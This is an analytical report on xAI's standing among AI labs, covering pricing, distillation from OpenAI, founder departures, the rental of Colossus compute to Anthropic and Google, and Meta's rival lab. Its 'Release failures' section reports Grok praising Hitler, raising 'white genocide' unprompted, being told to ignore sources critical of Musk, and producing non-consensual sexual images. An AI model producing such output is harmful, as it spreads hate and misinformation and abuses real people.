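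Prices are a limited way to compare the 2026 models. xAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.6, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5. A wealthy owner can subsidize prices, so low prices alone are weak evidence of skill. But Artificial Analysis also found that Grok 4.6 finished the long office projects in about 53 steps on average, against 103 for Claude Opus 5, and read only a quarter as much input. Subsidies can't explain that efficiency. Opus 5 did the work better, though, so some of its extra steps presumably helped.

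### Borrowing from OpenAI

Grok's scores may also partly reflect OpenAI's work. Musk testified in April that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and added that AI companies generally do this to one another. A developer can train its model on a rival model's answers or have the rival model grade its model's attempts. Either way, the developer gets examples of good reasoning without first working out how to produce them.

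Musk's answer of "partly" doesn't establish which Grok models benefited or how many points they gained, so nobody outside the company can tell how much OpenAI's models contributed to the scores. Distillation is most plausible as an explanation for a model like Grok-2, which arrived a few months after its rivals and scored about the same. It explains less about Grok 4, which beat every model xAI could have copied, although a developer can start with distillation and then improve the model through reinforcement learning.

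AI-generated training text can come from a laboratory's own models as well as a rival's. SiliconANGLE reports that xAI used Grok 4.5 to help prepare Grok 4.6, in the stage where a model learns from sample questions and answers. Once a laboratory has a good model of its own, it can do more of this training without anyone's permission.

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor shows how permission can be withdrawn. Cursor had offered its users OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the models on 12 November and wouldn't provide future ones, including Astra. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited Musk's testimony, which it described as an admission that xAI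 had broken those terms, and an earlier breach of contract by Twitter, now X, after Musk bought it.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when 12 November came, then announced a new agreement on 2 December that gave the tool the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. SpaceX had changed the tool's name from Cursor to Grok Build that week. In return, the agreement strengthens protections around how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used.

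The threat was limited even before the agreement. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. In its notice, OpenAI was concerned about what Cursor's new owner might do, and didn't accuse Cursor itself of distilling anything.

Still, $60 billion didn't secure access to the models that many of Cursor's customers wanted. OpenAI's contract let it cancel after a change of ownership, and it was able to withhold its newest model until SpaceX agreed to new terms. Cursor's records of programmers at work are also less valuable to xAI if many of them contain answers from OpenAI's models that xAI isn't allowed to use for training. An entrant that relies on a rival's models in any of these ways has to keep the rival's consent, hide its use of them, or find a substitute such as an open-weight model.

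### Reliability, products and research

On 8 July 2025, just after xAI changed Grok's instructions, the version that answered users on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day, xAI unveiled Grok 4, which had record test scores. The failure lay in how xAI checked the change before millions of people saw it, which tests of science and mathematics did not measure. Tested procedures for such checks are a part of organizational depth that benchmarks can easily miss.

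xAI caught a smaller fault in Grok 4.7 before release. The September report from IT之家 says that reinforcement learning had probably penalized long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard tasks and didn't check its work carefully. The company delayed the launch to deal with it. This is the sort of side effect that experienced teams learn to expect, but other laboratories rarely publish their delays, so it's hard to say whether xAI has more of them.

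A model can also rank high on a test and still be unreliable. Grok 4.6 was one of the top two models on τ³-Banking, which tests how well a model handles a bank customer's request over several messages while using the bank's software, but it scored 50.7%. A bank that used it for such requests would presumably need people to handle about half of them.

Test scores also don't predict how many people use a product. SpaceX reported that monthly users of Grok's AI features rose 31%, from 89 million in December 2025 to 117 million in March 2026, even though Grok was well behind the leading models that spring. X gives Grok an audience that a better model from an unknown company wouldn't have. Musk had paid for that audience, so in this respect capital made up for a weaker model.

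Research ability is even harder to judge from a test score. A laboratory that invents a training method and one that copies it a few months later can get nearly identical scores. The difference between them would matter if leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods or selling access to their models, because the copier would then have to find the next improvement itself. Grok 4's gain over Grok 3 suggests that xAI could find some improvements itself in 2025, but many of the people responsible for that gain have since left.

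## Staff records, filings and insider accounts: departures and rented computing power

### The founding team

The people who built Grok 3 and Grok 4 had gained plenty of experience elsewhere. Seven of the eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk came from Google or its laboratory DeepMind.

| Founder | Came from | Known for | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Training infrastructure | June 2024 |
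| Christian Szegedy | Google | Batch normalization, which makes training more stable | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | AlphaStar, a program that plays the game StarCraft II | August 2025 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | Choosing a large model's settings by testing small ones | January 2026 |
| Tony Wu | Google | Mathematical reasoning | February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting parameters | February 2026 |
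| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind | AlphaStar | By end of March 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | AlphaStar | By end of March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | How batch size affects training | By end of March 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Language models that handle longer texts | By end of March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Managing supercomputer projects | By end of March 2026 |

Some of this expertise was what a new laboratory would otherwise learn by failing. In 2022 Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI chose the settings for a model with 6.7 billion parameters by testing them on one with 40 million. The tests used about 7% as much computing power as training the full model.

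Several founders had also worked together before. Babuschkin, Kroiss and Pohlen were all on the AlphaStar team, and Szegedy and Wu had written papers together at Google. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda's results for stock analysts suggest that performance drops least for people who move with colleagues. xAI therefore started with a fair amount of organizational depth, which makes it a poor test of what capital can do without any, but a better test of whether a rich owner can attract and keep it.

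Later recruits joined on more ordinary terms. In 2025 xAI typically advertised engineering jobs at $180,000 to $440,000 a year plus shares, and jobs for "tutors", who write and grade examples for Grok, at $35 to $65 an hour. xAI reportedly had about 1,500 people doing such work by September 2025, when it dismissed about 500 of them. Total headcount is a bad measure of xAI's research strength because a large part of the staff did hourly work that the company could cut at short notice.

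### Eleven departures in 21 months

Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, returned to OpenAI about three months before Musk announced that Colossus 1 was running. Three more founders left over the next year and a half. According to *X-odus*, Nolan's (2026) Fortune article about the departures, Babuschkin started a venture capital firm and Yang left for health reasons. Szegedy left in the month xAI released Grok 3.

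xAI lost four founders in the nearly three years before its acquisition by SpaceX took effect on 2 February 2026. It lost seven more in the eight weeks that followed. Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure a week after the acquisition, and Ba, who led research and safety, followed the next day. The other five had left by the end of March.

Nolan writes that the exact reasons for the departures are unclear. She mentions reports of tension over technical demands and the pace of product development, and a Financial Times report that Musk was frustrated by low use of Grok's "companion" characters. Ba thanked Musk publicly and said he would stay close to the team. Farewell messages are weak evidence either way, because people who still own shares in a company have good reason to be polite about it.

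At least six researchers who weren't founders also left xAI in the few weeks before Nolan's article, and the general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering had all left within a year. One can't say whether six was a large share without knowing how many researchers xAI employed. Turnover was also high at other AI companies, though Nolan considered the scale at xAI unusual.

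A laboratory can survive losing its founders. By August 2024 only three of OpenAI's eleven co-founders remained, and the company has stayed at or near the frontier. But those departures took place over nearly nine years, during which many other employees had trained several generations of models. At xAI the whole group left within three years of the founding, and the later ones left so close together that they could hardly have trained one another's replacements.

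### Rebuilding under SpaceX

In February, Musk reorganized xAI into four teams, for the chatbot, coding, image generation and an automation project called Macrohard. He announced in March that the company was being rebuilt, and in May he dissolved it into SpaceX. In its prospectus, SpaceX acknowledges continuing "changes in personnel" and "organizational restructurings" in its AI business but doesn't name the people who left.

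Bloomberg reported that SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about that omission. SOC argued that the departures should have prompted SpaceX to consider an impairment test, a check on whether an asset has lost so much value that the company must record a loss. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors against buying them, so it wasn't a neutral observer.

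Even a published test might not have shown much about the founders' value. The merger reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion, but SpaceX accounted for it as a deal between companies under common control. In such deals, the buyer normally carries over the acquired company's existing book values instead of recording the purchase price. Most of what investors thought xAI's people were worth was probably never on SpaceX's books, so SpaceX couldn't have written it off.

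The reorganizing continued, and by September SpaceX had disbanded the team behind its image-generation tools, seven months after Musk had made image generation one of xAI's four main areas. It had also moved staff from a project called Digital Optimus to Grok's core functions. These details come from *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting. Moving people to the main product may have been sensible, but it also broke up teams that had only just begun working together. Penrose's theory implies that the remaining managers would have had to spend time settling people into new jobs.

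### Release failures before and after the new checks

Some of xAI's procedures were weak well before most of the founders left. In February 2025 users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. But xAI had let one person change the instructions for a public product without anyone else's approval.

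In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization and bypassed the review process, and it promised additional checks and round-the-clock monitoring. The "MechaHitler" posts came less than two months later, so the new checks either didn't cover the change that led to those posts or didn't work.

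Around the end of the year, Grok users flooded X with sexualized images of real people who hadn't consented, and some images allegedly showed children. Nolan reports that xAI blocked such requests after a delay. A laboratory doesn't need rare expertise to foresee this misuse, and other companies had already published rules and filters for it.

The four episodes are consistent with a lack of tested procedures, but they could also reflect what Musk, the owner, wanted. He had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. If he was willing to accept some offensive output as a result, more experienced staff would have changed little unless they could overrule him. The May failure is the clearest sign of missing organizational depth, because xAI said the change broke its own rules.

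### Why Colossus 1 was hard to use for Grok

xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok, but in May 2026 SpaceX rented the entire site to Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, it did so because its own teams had trouble using the site. She relies on a Bloomberg report that named three problems: delays in linking Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, aging network equipment, and a mixture of chip generations. The direct distance is closer to eight miles, but cables seldom run in a straight line.

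Distance slows the exchange of results between chips during training. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles through glass fiber, so a round trip takes about 160. That delay is negligible if two sites exchange results once per training step. But engineers often divide each layer of a model among several chips, which may have to exchange results 20,000 times per step. If those chips were ten miles apart, the round trips would add 3.2 seconds to a step that might otherwise take five.

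The usual solution is to keep the frequent exchanges inside one building and combine results between buildings only once per step. The amount of data then becomes the problem. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters, the size Musk gave for Grok 4.8, has a correction for each parameter, which comes to five terabytes at two bytes each. A link carrying ten terabits per second would take four seconds to send the corrections, though good software can send some of them while the chips are still calculating.

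Aging network equipment makes this worse, although Colossus 1 was less than two years old. An H100 server connects eight chips at the highest speed, and data going to other chips travels over the slower general network. Nvidia's later GB200 racks connect 72 chips directly, so software written for groups of 72 has to divide the work differently on the older machines.

Mixing faster and slower chips causes delays even inside one building, because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. Suppose half the chips in a job are twice as fast as the others. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones are idle half the time and the job uses only two thirds of the total capacity. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but the chips also differ in memory and need separately tuned software. SpaceX's newer sites avoid the problem by using only Blackwell chips, the generation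 that includes the GB200.

Experienced teams can overcome some of these difficulties. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centers. But Google had designed its own chips and networks over many years, whereas xAI added whatever Nvidia chips it could get as quickly as possible. Colossus 1 ended up with a mixture of chips partly because xAI built it so fast, a drawback that construction records don't show. A slower builder might have waited and filled the site with one kind of chip.

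None of these problems would have stopped Anthropic from using the site. It rented all of Colossus 1 and didn't have to connect it to SpaceX's other buildings. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the extra capacity would let Anthropic raise usage limits on its coding tool, which suggests much of it was for inference. Each copy of a finished model needs only a few servers, so a company can run some copies on old chips and others on new ones. xAI could have run its own models there this way if it had had enough users to keep more than 220,000 chips busy.

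Morningstar described the deal as a way to make money from dormant capacity, while Constantin writes that SpaceX did not have surplus capacity. The two accounts are compatible if the chips were idle because xAI couldn't use them well. But Constantin's explanation depends on a single news report, and SpaceX gave a different explanation in its prospectus, where it said it had enough computing power for both its own models and its customers. SpaceX's claim to have a "coherent" one-gigawatt cluster is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report, because the gigawatt seems to include Colossus 1.

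It would help to know the cluster's utilization before the rental. A very low figure would support Bloomberg's account, but it would depend on what was measured. A company may report the share of chips that are switched on, the share assigned to a job, or the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, and the same cluster can score 95% on the first measure and 20% on the last.

### The rental contracts

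SpaceX signed two large contracts within about a month. Anthropic's contract covers Colossus 1 and about 105,000 more chips at Colossus 2. Google's covers about 110,000 chips. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026) calculates the Google contract's full value as $30.4 billion.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Chips | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
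| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Price per chip per month | About $3,800 | About $8,400 |
| Full price runs | July 2026 to May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Total at full price | About $44 billion | About $30 billion |
| Earliest exit | After about six months | End of March 2027 |

Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic. Google was probably getting newer chips, since most of Anthropic's were at Colossus 1, and rental prices may also have risen. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could cancel if SpaceX didn't provide access to the chips by 30 September. After 2026, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

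The exit terms make the contracts worth much less than their totals suggest. According to SpaceX's first public prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, either party could leave the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice. The June version added that neither could give notice during the first three months. Together these terms guarantee about 180 days, which matches Musk's description of the deal on X. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computing power back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

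Six months of the Anthropic contract are worth between $5 billion and $7.5 billion, depending on the size of the discount in May and June. Google's minimum is about $5.5 billion. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales from cloud agreements signed that quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is much closer to the sum of the two minimums than to the $74 billion the contracts would bring in if they ran to full term.

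The rental income still changed SpaceX's AI business immediately. The segment's revenue rose 247% from a year earlier to $2.56 billion, including $1.6 billion from the new agreements. Without them, revenue would have been about $960 million, 30% more than a year earlier. Grok itself earned less than that, because the $960 million includes advertising on X.

Neither Anthropic nor Google had left by November, and Anthropic had greatly expanded its commitment. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filings show agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing power. Kitson puts Anthropic's current payments at about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the original price, and Google's at about $800 million, 13% below the contract price. SpaceX may have delivered fewer chips to Google than planned, which Particle News says would reduce the fee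 in proportion, or Kitson's figure may be approximate.

The two rivals were paying SpaceX $3.9 billion a month, more than it had spent each month on AI equipment in early 2026. Under the first two contracts alone, they had rented at least 435,000 chips, slightly more than the 420,000 that xAI had installed in the first four phases of the Colossus sites. SpaceX therefore needed the chips it had added after those phases to train Grok.

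### What Musk told his staff

The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Musk had privately told staff they were falling behind. According to Kitson's summary, he briefly renamed an internal chat group to say that the company was selling computing power because its own products weren't competitive. *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026), which takes its title from the group's new name, adds that Musk warned engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting chips.

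Musk also pressed technical staff to pay more attention to revenue per chip than to benchmark scores. This measure makes sense for a company that rents out chips, but it could harm a laboratory. A failed experiment earns nothing, and neither does a small training run that shows an idea isn't worth trying at full size. If engineers fear dismissal for wasting chips, they may avoid the experiments that would teach a young laboratory the most. But an owner who can rent out every chip at a high price has good reason to ask whether a doubtful experiment is worth the money.

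Kitson names no source inside the company, so the account of the messages depends on the New York Times having verified them. A joke in a chat group is also not a considered judgment. Musk often exaggerates, and he may have wanted to provoke his staff into working harder.

Musk's public statements support the same conclusion, however. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July he said no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best, and that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic. By then Anthropic was paying SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month, so he had some reason to praise it. But he was also asking investors to value SpaceX as an AI company, and praising a competitor's model did not help with that.

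xAI's own programmers frequently used Anthropic's Claude instead of Grok, according to an April Bloomberg report cited in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). Engineers at a company that sells a coding model would normally find its faults before customers do. Using Claude sped up their work but gave the Grok team less of the feedback it needed.

### Cursor as a second attempt to buy a team

SpaceX had started arranging to replace the missing expertise within a month of the last founder's departure. In April it agreed to give Cursor computing power and to work with it on Grok, in return for an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. If SpaceX declined, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services.

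An option let SpaceX see how the teams worked together before it bought the company, which few acquirers can do. But once SpaceX had signed, walking away would cost $10 billion, so going ahead cost only $50 billion more than refusing. That made the purchase easier to justify even if the partnership was disappointing.

Paying in shares also made the $60 billion price easier to afford. At the $135 offering price, it came to about 444 million shares, or 3% of SpaceX. An unlisted AI company without a rocket business could hardly have offered Cursor's owners shares that were as easy to value. xAI might therefore not have been able to make the purchase with its own money alone.

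Musk told Cursor's employees in August that the AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, The Information reported, citing five anonymous insiders. According to Pearl's summary of the report, employees had celebrated with rocket emojis when SpaceX announced the acquisition in June. If that enthusiasm was widespread, these employees differed from the acquired workers in Kim's study, most of whom had not chosen their new employer.

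The same insiders said that 45 people had left anyway since April, although Cursor had hired enough to grow overall. Whether that is a high rate depends on the size of the company. If Cursor had 300 employees in April, its annual departure rate was 39%, somewhat worse than the 33% first-year rate for acquired workers in Kim's study. If it had 900, the rate was 14%, close to normal for regular hires. It also matters whether the 45 included people who had trained models.

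Grok improved sharply during the partnership, so SpaceX seems to have obtained at least some working expertise. Musk had recruited individuals and small groups from many laboratories to form xAI in 2023, whereas in 2026 he bought a company whose staff already had shared tools, a product and customers. Whether SpaceX can keep those staff is still unknown, because the first year after the purchase doesn't end until August 2027.

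### Four explanations for the same record

A lack of organizational depth is one explanation for why xAI lost its lead and rented out its chips. On this account, the founders brought know-how, but the company was too young to have spread it to enough other people before they left. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity would predict this. Musk's admission that xAI needed rebuilding and the failures in reviewing Grok's instructions also fit this explanation well. Grok 4 fits it less well, because it briefly matched the best models on sale after three of the founders had left or were about to leave. xAI had enough depth to achieve that, so the explanation also needs to cover why xAI didn't keep that depth.

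Musk's management might explain the founders' departures. He set demanding schedules, merged xAI with two of his other companies within a year, and said publicly that the founders' work needed rebuilding while some of them were still leaving. A more patient owner with the same budget might have kept the team together. But SpaceX is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because its president, Gwynne Shotwell, has worked for Musk since 2002 and the company has kept its lead in rockets for years. His methods may suit rocket engineers better than AI researchers, who can easily find another well-paid job.

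The founders may instead have left because they had become rich. Seven of the eleven departures came soon after SpaceX bought xAI and exchanged xAI's shares for its own. But the founders could not yet sell their shares on the public market when they left. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June, and insiders could start selling around August, according to Condon (2026), in *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream*. By then all the founders had been gone for at least four months.

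A weaker version of this explanation is more plausible. Founders who leave can normally keep the shares they have earned, and SpaceX had long let employees sell some shares privately. Once the merger gave their shares a clear value, they had less reason to put up with a difficult job. But if their shares vested over four years, as is common in American technology companies, those leaving in early 2026 gave up roughly a quarter to a third of their original grants, so they were probably not leaving only for the money.

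High rental prices could explain the contracts even if xAI had not failed. SpaceX's AI segment lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company had $29 billion of debt. Anthropic's payments of $3.75 billion a quarter were about four times what the rest of the AI segment earned in the second quarter. Almost any owner would consider an offer like that, and Musk kept the right to take the chips back. According to Kitson, SpaceX also plans to spend $74 billion on new sites in Texas and Arizona, which suggests it now sees computing as a business in its own right.

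SpaceX's coming share sale also gave it a reason to want a well-known customer for its computing power, but that may not have been its main motive for the Anthropic deal. Fortune (2026) quoted analysts who thought the deal had everything to do with the share sale. One of them, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research, estimated that the deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The prospectus later put the price at $15 billion a year, four or five times his estimate. With that much revenue, SpaceX hardly needed another motive, and the companies expanded the deal after the share sale.

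But the price of chips depends partly on what laboratories can do with them. Anthropic would pay $3,800 a month for a chip only if it expected to get more than that from using it, and SpaceX would rent it out only if it expected to get less from using it itself. The contract therefore implies that both companies thought Anthropic could make better use of the chips. The rent is a rough market estimate of that advantage, but it doesn't show whether the advantage comes from better researchers or simply from having more paying customers and a better-known coding tool.

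These explanations can all be partly true. A difficult owner may drive people away sooner if they are already rich, their departure may leave the laboratory using its chips badly, and high rental prices then make the chips more valuable to someone else. The evidence seems to suggest that a combination of lost organizational depth and Musk's management caused the decline in early 2026, and that high prices explain why the rentals grew so quickly afterward.

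Better staff records would help tell these explanations apart. If researchers without valuable shares left as often as the founders, wealth can't be the main reason for the departures. If most left after a change of manager or a canceled project, management is a more likely reason. The experience of those who stayed also matters. If xAI had kept twenty people who had already completed a large training run, losing eleven founders would be a weak explanation for its drop to 17th place, and one would have to look at what those twenty were told to work on.

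How SpaceX uses its cancellation rights will be another test. If it takes back chips to train a promising model, even while rents are high, the rentals will look like a temporary use of spare capacity. If it extends the rentals while Grok falls further behind, that would suggest it has more chips than its researchers can use profitably.

Colossus 1 may offer the cleanest comparison, because Anthropic and xAI have both run the same chips there over the same network. If both published their utilization for similar training jobs, figures of 40% for Anthropic and 15% for xAI would show a large difference in skill that money and equipment could not explain. Similar figures would mean that the site was hard for anyone to use efficiently, and that xAI's main mistake was building it too hastily.

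## Comparison with other well-funded entrants

xAI is only one case, so it helps to look at what other laboratories did with a lot of early money. Picking famous ones would favor the successes. A fairer sample takes laboratories that got at least $1 billion in a single deal within two years of starting, before they had a model to match the best on sale, and that did so by the end of 2025. At least eight meet this rule: xAI, Meta's new laboratory, Moonshot AI, Inflection AI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus. The rule leaves out company divisions that grew gradually, such as Amazon's, because nobody can say when their clock started.

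### Meta's problem before the hiring

Meta had both chips and engineers. It had run an AI research laboratory since 2013 and had released several generations of its open-weight Llama models. In October 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Llama 4 was training on more than 100,000 H100 chips, about as many as xAI then had in Memphis.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed many people who tried it. Meta previewed the largest version, Behemoth, before it had finished training, but never released it. Behemoth scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 80% for Grok 3 two months earlier.

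An older laboratory had done worse than a new one with a similar number of chips, which looks bad for the theory that depth matters. But the two companies didn't put similar amounts of computing into their models. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token and about 30 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

or about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. Grok 3 also had a reasoning mode, which Behemoth lacked. Meta owned enough chips to train something bigger, so its trouble lay in how it used them, and buying more would not have been an obvious cure.

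### What Meta bought

Meta used its capital to recruit people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that organizes contractors to write and grade training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, but most of Scale's staff stayed behind. Google and OpenAI, which had both been Scale customers, soon cut back their work with it because Meta was the buyer, and this reduced the value of Meta's stake.

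Later that month Meta hired Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren from OpenAI, where Yu had led the perception team. Fortune (2025) reported that they would join Wang along with two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Meta also hired three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office who had earlier moved there together from Google. Meta was therefore hiring some small groups of colleagues as well as individual stars, and the research on stock analysts suggests that hiring groups works better.

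OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had previously worked at Meta for 11 years. It could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Wall Street Journal. Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum.

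An offer like that looks less strange next to the price of chips. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX was worth about $44 billion over three years. A researcher who made a cluster of that size just 3.4% more useful over the same period would be worth $1.5 billion. Meta's willingness to pay so much suggests that its managers thought they needed researchers to make good use of its chips and couldn't replace them with more chips, though it doesn't show that they were right about any particular researcher.

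### Who left

Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each left the new laboratory after less than a month, according to The Decoder (2025), and both returned to OpenAI. Zhao reportedly came close to leaving too, before Meta gave him the title of chief AI scientist. A Meta spokesperson said Zhao had co-founded the laboratory and been one of its leaders from the start, which doesn't rule out that he nearly left.

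Business Insider found that at least eight people had left within two months of the laboratory's launch. TipRanks's summary of the report describes most of them as veterans who had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure. Eight is a tiny share of a division with thousands of employees, and Meta called some attrition normal, but these veterans had knowledge of Meta's own systems that the new recruits lacked. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the small group where most of the expensive recruits worked. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's original AI laboratory, left soon afterwards to start a company.

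Tulloch stayed for about 11 months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new models and assistant in September 2026. If so, Meta at least kept him for a complete product cycle. Meta's arrangement with the AI security start-up Virtue AI also ended that autumn. A Meta spokesperson conceded that it "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

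Meta kept replacing the people it lost. Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) names two Apple researchers who moved to Meta that winter, one of them to the superintelligence group. In August Meta hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI early in 2026 (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Someone who changes employers so frequently brings recent knowledge of several laboratories but may not stay long enough to teach it to many colleagues.

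### What the new laboratory released

The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*), ten months after the Scale deal. An upgrade followed on 9 July (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*) and an open-weight model in August (BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026)).

The best result came on 2 September, when Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Grok 4.6 had scored 61 three weeks earlier. The two companies that had spent most heavily to catch up therefore reached nearly the same score at nearly the same time, although Meta was rebuilding an old organization and xAI was three years old.

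There are two reasons to discount Meta's result a little. Only Meta's partners could use the version that scored 62, while most of the models it competed with were on public sale. Meta also probably held third place only briefly, because Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists its first tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the next day.

Muse Wonder, a larger model, followed on 12 October with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Meta trained both at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data center in Ohio unrelated to Bezos's company. Wang called them "true frontier models", and Meta's charts showed them matching or beating the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, was more reserved, judging them level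 on paper with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but not better than Claude Opus 5.5. It also criticized their pricing and Meta's support for business customers.

Independent tests were less kind. Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of its index on 27 October.

| Model | Score on the new index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
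| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |

The two Muse scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the others when it launched the index. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Muse Wonder by 11 points at less than a fifth of the cost. Muse Wonder Full did better on some tests and had the highest score of any model on one of the nine, which uses PDF documents. It is unlikely to have scored above 50 overall, since OpenAI and Anthropic models held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next.

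Meta's measured gap grew from about one point behind Claude Opus 5 to 14 points behind that model's successor in two months, partly because Artificial Analysis switched to a new index. The new index draws 60% of its weight from private test sets or hidden answers, and the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one jumped from 3 points to 12 when the index changed. Meta's models may likewise have been better at the older, more public tests. That would be an old weakness that the new index exposed, rather than a sudden decline.

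Meta anticipated this complaint. Its launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), compares scores on tasks Meta had targeted in post-training with scores on tasks it hadn't. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted. This is a sensible check, and more than most developers publish, but Meta chose both sets of tasks.

The small model, Muse Ember, is stronger evidence of Meta's engineering skill. It matched Claude Haiku 5.5's best score at about a third of the cost. Meta designed it for tasks that agents repeat often, such as calling tools and reading long documents. It is weaker than similar models on factual knowledge. On one test it answered 21% of questions correctly, compared with 35% for Haiku 5.5, mostly because it declined to answer so often. Its low price, like Grok 4.6's, may partly reflect a subsidy.

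### Repair or replacement

Paying to recruit researchers did get Meta back into contention, in well under two years even when counted from the Scale deal. Meta dates the start of its "ground-up overhaul" to about August 2025, which makes the turnaround look two months shorter.

It is less clear whether they repaired the existing organization. Meta put most of the star recruits in a separate group, rebuilt its training software from scratch, and then cut jobs in the older teams. That is closer to founding a new laboratory inside a company that already had the data centers. Meta seems to have avoided much of the trouble that Cohen and Levinthal would have expected in fitting outsiders into old routines, because it discarded those routines.

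The effect of the recruits can't be separated from that of Meta's other spending. Its capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, nearly six times that of SpaceX's AI segment. But Meta also had plenty of chips when it made Llama 4, so the recruits explain the change better than the new chips do, at least for the first Muse models.

### Five smaller laboratories and one from Beijing

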